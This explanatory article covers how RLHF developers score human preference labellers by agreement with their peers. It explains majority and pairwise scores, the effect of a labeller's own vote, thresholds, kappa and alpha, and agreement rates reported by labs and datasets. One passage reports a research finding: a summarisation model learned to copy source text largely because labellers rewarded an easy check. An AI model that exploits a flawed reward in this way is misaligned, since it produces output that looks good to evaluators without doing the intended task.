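# Scoring human labellers by agreement with their peers in preference data

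## What preference labels are and why labellers are scored

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person thought was better. AI developers collect thousands of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give the kind of answer that people choose. Labellers, also called annotators, raters or crowdworkers, are usually paid, and whoever pays them wants to know whether they work carefully.

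One common check is to give the same items to several labellers and count how often each person's choices match those of the others, who form that person's peer group. The result is a peer-agreement score. It is easy to compute, and it picks out people who click without reading. It is less clear how well it picks out good judgement, and that depends on what a preference label is evidence of.

### From one comparison to a trained model

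*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, which serves as the prompt, a man of twenty asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. He and a girl he met at a festival are going to cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wonders what to bring. His own summary mentions the three-year relationship, the beach and his terror. A summary from one of the trained models leaves out the relationship, mentions the cycling, and describes him as "a bit nervous and excited". A labeller would read the post and both summaries, then pick one of the summaries.

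The researchers wanted the summary that best conveys the post to someone who will never read it. Two careful people could apply that standard here and still disagree about whether the earlier relationship is essential or a distraction.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes each preference record as four items: the prompt, the first answer, the second answer, and a label that is 1 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 0 if not. The record does not show why the labeller chose that answer or whether they read both answers to the end.

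Many interfaces collect more than a choice between two answers. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces the labeller to lean one way. Lambert says almost everyone then reduces the graded answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" text before training. Other projects ask for rankings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed labellers four to nine answers at a time and split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so one careless ranking can add many bad comparisons to the data.

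Developers next use the pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would be likelier to choose. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the labellers' choices. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

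If the rewards are a = 2 and b = 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability that a labeller prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward three higher for A gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the dataset become more probable under this formula. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if he picks B. The resulting push on the gap between the two rewards is proportional to the probability of the answer he did not pick, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that goes against the current estimate therefore has almost three times the effect of one that agrees with it. This is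 desirable if the labeller saw something that the model's estimate did not reflect, but not if he was clicking at random.

Once the reward model is trained, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, partly because the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike anything in its training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the same pairs. In both methods, a careless label counts as much as a careful one unless somebody removes it or gives it less weight.

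### Why careless work is hard to see

Liu and colleagues attribute bad work to fatigue, lack of expertise, and the temptation to save effort by answering at random when no one is monitoring, rather than to any intent to do the job badly. Employers in most trades could check the product, but there are three obstacles to checking preference labels.

Most preference items have no answer key. Labelling a photograph of a dog as a cat is clearly a mistake, but according to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example when asking which poem is better or which tone is kinder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI team, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), asked labellers to pick the best of four texts and found significant disagreement even among people who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. They wrote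 that this made it hard to detect problematic labellers quickly. A program can check some responses, such as the answer to a mathematical problem or whether a text is in lower case as instructed, but in those cases developers can build the pairs automatically and hardly need labellers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if the true answer were available for every item, nobody would have to pay for annotation.

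The second obstacle is that a careless click looks the same as an honest choice. Liu and colleagues model a labeller who reads a share s of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a proportion p of careful people would choose answer A, the labeller chooses A with probability s × p + (1 − s) / 2. A few values show how little we can learn from a single label.

| Careful people who would choose A | Labeller always careful | Careful on four items in five | Never careful |
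|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the last row, a close call in the strict sense, the careful labeller and the coin-flipper produce identical data. Even on the first row, a careful labeller picks the less popular answer one time in ten, so a single unpopular choice doesn't prove carelessness. Only a run of them, on items where people mostly agree, starts to suggest it. Carelessness is probably harder to detect in practice than in the model, which treats all of it as random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer saves just as much effort as one who picks at random, but his choices follow a pattern that may well match other people's.

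The finished AI system doesn't help developers judge a single labeller either. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which noisier labels were associated with worse summaries and dialogue, so bad labels matter in large numbers. But developers pool each labeller's work with many others', often add AI-generated data, and later judge the trained model on dozens of measures. A developer could in principle retrain the model without one person's labels and compare the results, but that would take a full training run for every labeller, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that separate runs of the same method already vary considerably.

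Delay in detecting poor labellers makes this worse. Ziegler and colleagues at first fed labels into training almost as they arrived. By the time their contractor, Scale AI, found that a worker was labelling poorly, some of that worker's choices might already have gone into the reward model, and the team often noticed a fall in data quality only after a training run had ended. Even a rough score is therefore useful if it is available while labelling is still under way.

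### Four things to compare a labeller with

Neither a single label nor the finished model can settle whether a labeller's work is good, so quality control relies on comparison, most naturally with the labeller's peers. Harvey and colleagues found that annotation teams often use agreement between labellers as their main signal of quality, because anyone can calculate it once several people have labelled the same item, even without a known answer. They also observe that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference. Having several people label the same item also costs money. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, most comparisons were labelled by just one contractor each, while Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different people. A peer score may therefore be based on a small part of a labeller's work.

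Labellers can also be scored against an expert instead of their peers. The expert, such as a senior labeller or a member of the research team, judges a sample of the same items. In the *Safe RLHF* (2023) project, the researchers checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch if agreement reached 90%. They did not require 100%, partly because of cost and partly because that would have introduced their own biases into the data.

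An employer can also check labellers with gold questions, which are items with answers fixed in advance and mixed in with the ordinary work. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports using both gold questions and a peer comparison on a set of 64,390 pairs of videos. The peer comparison gave a figure for the whole dataset, while results on the planted pairs, which made up 5% of the total, determined whose work was discarded.

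Lastly, a labeller's answer can be compared with his own earlier answer to the same item, which measures his self-consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated comparisons after three days made the same choice in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between people is also present within one person.

### Reliability and validity

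All of these comparisons produce a rate of agreement, which can differ from the share of answers the labeller got right. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability, in the definition Harvey and colleagues use, is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity is whether it is correct.

Suppose five people on a railway platform read the time from the station clock, which is ten minutes slow. They agree with one another, and each gives the same reading if asked twice. Their readings are reliable but wrong, so all five miss the train. A sixth passenger with an accurate watch would appear to be the one who was mistaken.

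Comparing labellers with their peers and repeating questions both catch random clicking, given enough items, but neither catches an error that labellers share. Ziegler and colleagues ran into something close to this. They told labellers to penalise inaccurate or redundant summaries but gave no instruction about copying. After training on 60,000 comparisons, their model mostly copied. In its summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles came whole from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source, unchanged, to the human summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles.

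Part of the labellers' preference for copied text has an innocent explanation, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found the copying model accurate in 26 from one and 29 from the other. Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy explained the whole preference. They wrote that checking for copying is quick, so labellers who mainly did that could work fast, and that the team had failed to notice and penalise this. Two labellers who took the same shortcut would tend to agree. On the Reddit task, labellers did agree with one another somewhat more often than with the researchers, though that comparison used only 100 items.

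The same gap can exist within one labeller. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one labeller who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The first may give the same answer each time a question is repeated and still be judging something other than what the developer meant. Repeating questions won't reveal this, so someone has to ask how the labeller understood the word.

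Ghafouri and colleagues go further and doubt that there is always a preference to measure. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no settled opinion and answered anyway. They concede that a stable preference probably lies behind the choice when one answer is clearly better than the other. Their doubt is strongest for judgements about harm, fairness or controversial advice. In their tests, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Choosing whom to exclude can therefore change what people appear to want, though the result does not show which majority was right.

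Comparing labellers with an expert or a gold question is a better test of validity than comparing them with their peers, but it is only as good as the expert or the answer key. The gold questions that Scale AI used for Ziegler and colleagues were mostly items on which several trusted labellers had agreed, so the known answer was the consensus of a smaller, more carefully chosen group. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to avoid producing another model that mostly copied from the source text, so they trained their labellers closely and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. They could defend that choice because they had defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good. The choice is harder to defend for a general assistant, and Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers,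 and not with broader human values.

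## How a labeller's score is computed from the answers of peers

A peer-agreement score averages many comparisons between a labeller's answers and those of his peers, and it depends on who the peers are and how the employer combines their answers. The employer compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to retrain the labeller, have somebody else redo his items, or stop sending him work.

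### Assigning items and choosing peers

The employer first has to decide how many people will label each item. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether posts on a Reddit forum were for Brexit, against it or neither. This is classification rather than preference labelling, but the team documented its scoring in unusual detail. A task covered five posts and cost ten cents plus a 20% commission, so each label cost 2.4 cents, and the eight labels the team wanted for every post cost about 19 cents. Collecting multiple labels for only a sample of the items, as Ziegler and colleagues did, costs less.

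The labellers also have to work separately. According to *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a chapter on testing reliability, agreement should come from a shared understanding of the written guidelines, not from discussing individual cases. Two people who confer can agree even if neither has read the answers. On the labelling platform Encord, labellers do not see one another's labels.

A labeller's peers are usually whoever else happened to label the same items. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, collected ratings of AI answers from about 1,000 people, so any two of them rarely had many items in common. In a project of that size, a labeller's score compares him with different peers from item to item.

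A labeller's score can change when the employer recruits different peers, even if all the labeller's own answers stay the same. In small trial batches, Rizoiu and colleagues measured the share of labels that matched the majority, leaving out posts on which workers were badly split. The share was 72% with no restriction on country, 74% with workers from four English-speaking countries only, and 84% with British workers only, although there were too few British workers to finish the work.

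### Two ways to count agreement

The employer can reduce the peers' answers to a single consensus and check whether the labeller matched it. In a leave-one-out comparison, the consensus for a labeller is the answer that most of the *other* labellers chose. If y(i, j) is labeller i's choice on item j, and m(−i, j) is the majority choice of everyone except i, then

majority score of i = (items where y(i, j) = m(−i, j)) / (items where the others have a majority)

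Alternatively, the employer can skip the consensus and compare the labeller with each peer in turn:

pairwise score of i = (peer answers that match i's answer) / (peer answers compared with i's answer)

The two formulas give different scores when the peers disagree. Suppose three of a labeller's four peers chose answer A. Under the majority formula, he scores 1 if he also chose A and 0 if he chose B. Under the pairwise formula, he scores 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A minority answer therefore lowers a labeller's score less under the pairwise formula, so pairwise scores lie closer together.

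In the following example, five labellers compare the same ten pairs of answers. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan read the answers, while Eva chooses by flipping a coin.

| Labeller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| Ben | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Cleo | A | B | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A |
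| Dan | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | B |
| Eva | B | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | A |

On item 5, Ben chose B and three of his four peers chose A, so the item counts as a mismatch for him. Ana chose A, but her peers split two against two, so there is no majority to compare her with and the item is left out of her score. Repeating this for every labeller and item gives the middle column below. The left-hand column shows the scores if the employer mistakenly includes the labeller's own vote in the majority.

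| Labeller | Match with majority, own vote included | Match with majority, own vote left out, ties dropped | Mean pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 of 10 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 70% |
| Ben | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 9 (67%) | 62.5% |
| Cleo | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 67.5% |
| Dan | 7 of 10 (70%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 57.5% |
| Eva | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 42.5% |

Eva comes last in every column, as she should, but ten items are far too few to justify acting on the result. Unlike kappa and alpha, none of these scores corrects for agreement by chance.

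### Why a labeller's own vote must be left out

On items 6 and 10, the four people who read the answers split evenly, so Eva's coin flip decided the majority. If her own vote counts, she gets credit for agreeing with a majority she created. This accounts for two of her five matches in the left-hand column.

The distortion is worst with small panels, which are also the cheapest. Suppose one of three labellers flips a coin and the other two agree on 65% of items. On those items the coin-flipper can't change the majority and matches it half the time, which adds 32.5 percentage points to his score. On the other 35%, his vote breaks the tie, so he always matches the majority. His total is 67.5%. If the employer removes his vote from the majority and drops the items on which his peers disagree, he scores 50%, as expected by chance.

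If two peers agree on a share a of the items, a labeller who flips a coin scores 1 − a/2 when his own vote is included in the majority. He gets 55% if his peers agree on 90% of the items and 75% if they agree on only half, so his score rises as the items get harder.

A third labeller as careful as the other two would also gain from having his own vote included, but less than the coin-flipper would. If every pair among the three agrees on 65% of items, all three agree on 47.5%. The careful labeller would score 82.5% with his own vote included and 73% without it. He would outscore the coin-flipper by 15 points when labellers' own votes are included and by 23 when they are not.

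Leaving out a labeller's vote corrects only his own score. Eva's coin flips still count when the employer scores everyone else, which is a reason to remove bad labellers and then recalculate. In the example, however, removing Eva lowers Ana's score from 100% to 80%. The remaining four are split evenly on items 6 and 10, so each has one peer who agrees and two who disagree, and all four get a mismatch. Pairwise scoring would give each of them a third of a point instead. Majority scores from panels of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and a threshold that works for five labellers may be wrong for four.

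### Ties, graded answers and rankings

When tied items are dropped, a three-to-two split among five labellers can lower a labeller's score but cannot raise it. Each of the three in the majority has two peers who agree with him and two who disagree, so the item is dropped from his score. Each of the two in the minority has one peer who agrees and three who disagree, so the item counts as a mismatch. All three of Ben's mismatches in the example came from three-to-two splits, so his score is low only because he was in the minority on the most closely split items.

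One remedy is to give half a point for a tie. Ben then scores 65% and Ana 80%, which narrows the gap from 33 points to 15, and a labeller who guesses at random still averages 50%. Another remedy is to ask more labellers. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues began with three labellers per item and brought in two more if the first three gave helpfulness ratings more than two points apart on a five-point scale. They needed 3.41 labellers per item on average.

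Scoring graded preferences requires a measure of the distance between grades. If the scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), an employer might give each pair of labellers a score of 1 − (d/6)², where d is the difference between their grades. Identical grades score 1 and opposite extremes score 0. Grades of −3 and −1 score 0.89, but so do grades of −1 and +1, where the labellers disagree about which answer is better. Since training usually uses only the direction of the grade, a labeller could get a high score while often contributing the opposite training label from his peers. An employer can avoid this by scoring direction and strength separately.

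For full rankings, an exact match is too strict. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, and swapping two neighbours would count as total disagreement. *Inside the data factory* (2024), a post by Labelbox, which sells labelling software and labour, recommends rank correlations such as Kendall's tau. Tau takes the number of pairs of answers that two labellers put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If one labeller ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, they agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the second labeller instead moves A from first place to last, they agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so tau is 0. A labeller's score is his average tau with his peers.

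### What labelling platforms report

Many employers never write these formulas themselves, because their labelling software shows an agreement figure. The figures differ from one product to another.

HumanSignal's Label Studio software compares every pair of annotations on an item and averages the results, according to its documentation page *Task agreement and how it is calculated*. For a choice between two answers, a pair scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. A separate grid shows how well each annotator agrees with every other one. RedBrick AI, another platform, describes the same method of averaging over pairs.

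With three labellers and two options, the pairwise score for an item can only be 100% or 33%. In HumanSignal's example, three people choose their favourite of two answers, and two of them pick the same one. The score is 33% because only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, whereas the share of people who chose the winning answer is 67%. HumanSignal's *Built-in agreement metrics reference* lists both "Pairwise" and "Consensus" as methods for exact matching, so a manager has to know which one is in use before deciding whether 33% is a concern.

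Label Studio also lets a manager set a minimum level of agreement that an item must reach before it counts as complete. This makes sense when someone mislabelled an item through carelessness, but on a close call, additional careful labellers may keep disagreeing.

According to Labelbox's *Quality analysis*, managers can see a labeller's average consensus score on his profile. Two labellers' answers to a single-choice question score either 0% or 100%. When a form asks several questions, the score can be lower than the share of questions on which the labellers agree. In Labelbox's example, two people answer three questions, agree on the first and disagree on the other two. Their score is 20%, not 33%, because the formula divides the one shared answer by the five different answers they selected, one for the first question and two for each of the others.

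When an item has several sets of labels, Labelbox treats the first set entered as the "consensus", whether or not most labellers agree with it, until a reviewer picks a different one. A developer who exported these defaults without a review would be training on the answers of whoever labelled each item first. Labelbox recalculates the agreement score whenever someone adds or changes a label, so a manager can follow it as labelling continues.

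### Setting a threshold and acting on it

A threshold means little unless the reader knows what score guessing would produce. A labeller who picks each option with equal chance will match peers about half the time with two options, a third with three, and a quarter with four. Two documented projects set thresholds below the score expected from guessing.

In the Brexit study, the first two full batches of 1,000 posts had much lower agreement than the trial batches. When Rizoiu and colleagues checked the labels, they found several very productive workers who were not reading the posts. Some answered at random, while others followed a fixed pattern. All had met the usual entry requirements on Mechanical Turk, an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 1,000 tasks. The team thought that such workers keep high approval rates because employers hesitate to reject work, fearing bad reviews on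 sites where workers rate employers.

The team then calculated each worker's Majority Agreement Proportion, the share of their labels that matched the majority of the other seven people who labelled the same post. It flagged anyone below 0.25 as malicious, removed that person's labels and had the posts labelled again. For later batches, it invited only workers with a proportion of at least 0.5 over at least 20 labels.

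The study reports that agreement in the two bad batches rose from 0.746 to 0.87 and from 0.710 to 0.91 after the clean-up, counting only posts on which at least five of the eight workers agreed. Over all posts, agreement rose less, from 0.671 to 0.757 in one batch and from 0.597 to 0.716 in the other. The five-of-eight filter also discarded more posts after the clean-up. In the second batch, it discarded 68% of posts, up from 57%, so the 0.91 figure covers only about a third of them. Some rise was inevitable, because removing workers who disagree with the majority leaves those who agree with it. The team had also inspected the labels and found that they made no sense, which is better evidence that the score identified the right workers.

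With three options, a worker who guesses at random should score about 0.33, which will usually keep him above the 0.25 threshold. The requirement of 0.5 for later batches was more useful against random guessing. The 0.25 threshold is better at catching people who always give a rare answer. In the final dataset, 18% of the posts were against Brexit, so someone who always chose "anti-Brexit" would score about 0.18. Someone who always chose "neither", the correct label for 78% of the posts, would score about 0.78 and would have joined the list of approved workers.

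For *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) asked workers whether sentences, mostly from restaurant and business reviews, were positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and collected five answers per sentence. After each batch of 3,000 to 5,000 sentences, they measured how often each worker agreed with the majority. They stopped using anyone who disagreed more than 80% of the time and had other people relabel that person's sentences. The final dataset keeps only the answers of the five workers with the best agreement on each sentence.

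A random guesser with four options would disagree about 75% of the time, so this threshold is also lenient. The researchers thought the procedure made the labels much better and removed many that looked random, but they based this on intuition, not an independent test. They said they did not know why particular workers disagreed. The reasons might include inattention, poor reading or confusion about the task, but also "a genuinely different perspective" on what a sentence conveys. They warned that removing such people could bias the dataset.

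Potts and colleagues reduced the harm to workers. They paid workers for all their work, including labels the researchers threw away. They also used a setting that stops a worker from getting more of the same tasks without rejecting his work or blocking him, either of which can damage his record on the platform. An employer who rejects the work instead can leave a worker unpaid for disagreeing with his peers.

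Employers can also respond to a low score without dismissing the labeller. Labelbox gives each labeller a "trust score", which combines past accuracy and consistency with factors such as how many tasks they complete. Labelbox says that people with high scores may get more important work, while those with low scores may get extra training or closer supervision. That seems better than dismissing someone over a doubtful score, since a supervisor can find out whether the labeller was careless or saw something different.

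### Removing answers instead of people

NVIDIA's preference datasets use agreement differently, to select grades and items. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare two answers on the scale from −3 to +3, with no zero. For each item, they kept the three grades closest together, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the item if those three grades spanned more than two points. In one of their examples, the grades are −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the item is dropped.

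This procedure does not score labellers. If a labeller's grade is far from the others, the procedure drops that grade without affecting his other work. Under a majority vote, grades of −1, −1 and +1 would favour the first answer two to one and count against the third labeller. Here they average −0.33, which rounds to zero, and the researchers leave the item out of training. About 22% of items ended up at zero.

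Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.489 in the raw grades to 0.843 after the researchers discarded outlying grades and widely split items, and to 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. Choosing the three most similar grades is bound to raise agreement, even if nobody read anything, though the researchers took the first increase as a sign that removing outliers works. With five labellers, the two-point rule can never reject an item, even if all five click at random. Because the scale has only six values and skips zero, either the lowest three or the highest three of any five grades will lie within two points of one another. The final kappa measures agreement only among the grades that were kept, so an employer can't use it to judge how carefully the labellers worked.

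Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the same rule to the work of more than 6,400 labellers and ended up with 40,476 items and a kappa of 0.890. They suggest that labellers may split widely because the task was too subjective or because some of them missed something important. The rule discards the item in either case. That is reasonable if the aim is a clean training set, but it also discards information about the labellers, because a quality score should record when a labeller misses something important.

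NVIDIA's projects also removed labellers. For the earlier HelpSteer2 ratings, the contractor Scale AI discarded the work of labellers whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently had low agreement with others. Together with other filters, this excluded about half of all the ratings collected. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, but the team also clarified its guidelines over that period, so the rise can't be attributed to the removals alone. Wang and colleagues allowed a two-point difference between ratings, partly because they acknowledged that differences may reflect individual preferences rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

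### Catching random clicking

Peer comparison is good at finding labellers who don't read the items, and it needs no answer key. It can also cost little, because the employer can calculate the score from labels they may want anyway to make the final answers more reliable.

The alternatives often take more effort to set up. Rizoiu and colleagues also tried an unpaid entrance test of ten hand-picked posts. Under a strict version, nobody completed any work before the batch expired. Under a looser one, 47 people took the test and 11 reached the pass mark of 80%, but workers finished only 20 of the 1,600 tasks. The peer score needed no test and deterred no one, and the team could apply it to labels it had already bought. It also works at a scale where checking each person by hand would be hard. In the first round of DynaSent alone, 1,978 people labelled sentences, and a short program could compare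 all of them with the majority after each batch.

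## How much agreement preference data can show

Suppose a labeller matches his peers on 73% of items. Whether that is a good score depends on what he would get by guessing and what a careful person would get on the same items. Kappa and alpha correct for guessing, but they don't measure how high a careful person could score, which is often well below 100% on preference data.

### Correcting for chance

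Chance-corrected statistics start from two rates. The observed agreement, Po, is the share of comparisons between labellers in which the answers match. The expected agreement, Pe, is the share that would match if people gave each answer as often as before but without looking at the items. Then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

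Cohen's kappa compares two particular labellers who judged the same items and calculates Pe from each labeller's own answer frequencies. In the earlier ten-item example, Ana and Ben agreed on seven items. Ana chose A six times and Ben five times, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of items and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Pe is the sum, 50%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

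Fleiss' kappa works for groups of more than two labellers, and *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses it for that reason. Every item needs the same number of labels, though not from the same people, and Pe is calculated from everyone's pooled answers. The five labellers in the example agreed in 60% of pairings and chose A 26 times out of 50, so Pe is just over 50% and kappa is 0.20. Kappa rises to 0.43 without Eva, who flipped a coin.

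Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle items with different numbers of labels, and on a graded scale it can weight large differences more than small ones. For two-way choices with plenty of data, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For the five labellers, it is 0.21. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used alpha for data with four labels per item on a five-step scale. Cohen's kappa works for only two labellers, and researchers don't usually apply Fleiss' kappa to ordered grades.

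If the interface shuffles which answer appears first, each labeller will choose the first answer about half the time. The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and the formula simplifies to kappa = 2 × Po − 1, where Po is the raw agreement. Raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. The gap in kappa is large because 73% is 23 points above the 50% that guessing would produce, while 63% is only 13 points above it.

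### When one answer dominates

If nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every item, two people who gave that answer just as often without reading the items would still agree almost all the time. Kappa can then be close to zero even though raw agreement is close to 100%.

Two people checked 400 test situations for *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a test of how AI assistants use remembered preferences. One judged the user's request natural and answerable in 397 situations and the other in 394, and they never rejected the same one. They agreed 97.75% of the time, but chance alone would give 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. Their agreement on whether the remembered preference applied was only slightly higher, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985 because about half the situations called for each answer. The low kappa means there is no evidence that the two people could agree on which requests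 were bad, but it doesn't prove that either was careless.

In preference data, this effect depends on how the employer names the options. Suppose answers from model X beat answers from model Y in 85% of comparisons, and two labellers agree on 80% of items. If the employer records each choice as "first" or "second", with positions shuffled, Pe is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If the same choices are recorded as "X" or "Y", Pe is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.22. The lower kappa is appropriate for checking whether labellers agree on the exceptional cases where Y did better. The higher one is more useful for judging whether they read the answers, since a labeller who doesn't know which model wrote which answer can't favour X without reading.

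Pooling ratings from different questions can raise kappa. In the drug-discovery study, people rated AI output on several qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. The pooled kappa was 0.54, higher than the average of the separate values. If output usually scores high on one quality and low on another, two people who know only which quality they are rating will agree more often than the pooled frequencies predict.

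### Published agreement rates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, report that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and whose labels the team did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not produce the higher agreement, though the two groups may have judged different items.

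In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 items and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. They had let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had selected them mainly for the quality of their conversations, not for agreement. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

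The difference between 73% and 63% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's labellers were more careful. In the earlier summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that the researchers on that project agreed with one another 73% of the time. A labeller who scored 72% there was doing about as well as the people who had written the instructions.

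Agreement also depends on the question labellers are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. A possible reason, which Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019, is that a labeller may be sure that one summary is inaccurate and another leaves something out, but still find it hard to say which fault is worse.

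Studies from 2025 and 2026 report agreement rates from barely above chance to nearly 80%. For *TaP* (2025), people compared two language models' answers to 300 prompts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports. Weak reports were removed first, which made the comparisons harder. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers 400 comparisons of responses in conversations about dementia care, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) covers judgements of which argument is more persuasive. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a preprint by Jha, an independent researcher, analyses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons.

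| Study | Who was compared with whom | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Annotators with one another, ties allowed | Nearly 80% | – |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts with one another | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students with one another, ties allowed | 59% | Weighted kappa 0.40 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Annotators with one another | 56% | Alpha 0.12 |
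| Jha | Two experts on each item, ties allowed | 49.9% | – |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters with one another | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |

The participants in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had passed two attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain the 56%. People may just differ in what they find persuasive.

Agreement rates that count a tie as a third answer understate how well labellers agree, because guessing produces fewer matches. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first answer 43% of the time, the second 37%, and neither 20%. Those frequencies give a chance agreement (Pe) of 36%, so 59% agreement, corrected for chance, is equivalent to about 68% on a two-way choice.

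Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 items from the Anthropic data in two ways, with two people on each item. On one occasion they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and on another they compared the two answers directly. The two people agreed on 54% of items when the researchers turned the separate scores into preferences, and on 59% with direct comparison. Weighted kappa, which treats a tie as halfway between the two choices, was 0.38 for separate scores and 0.40 for direct comparison. If a tie counts as compatible with either choice, agreement was higher for separate scores (86%) than for direct comparison (81%). The researchers found no evidence that comparisons give better data than single scores, although developers often assume they do.

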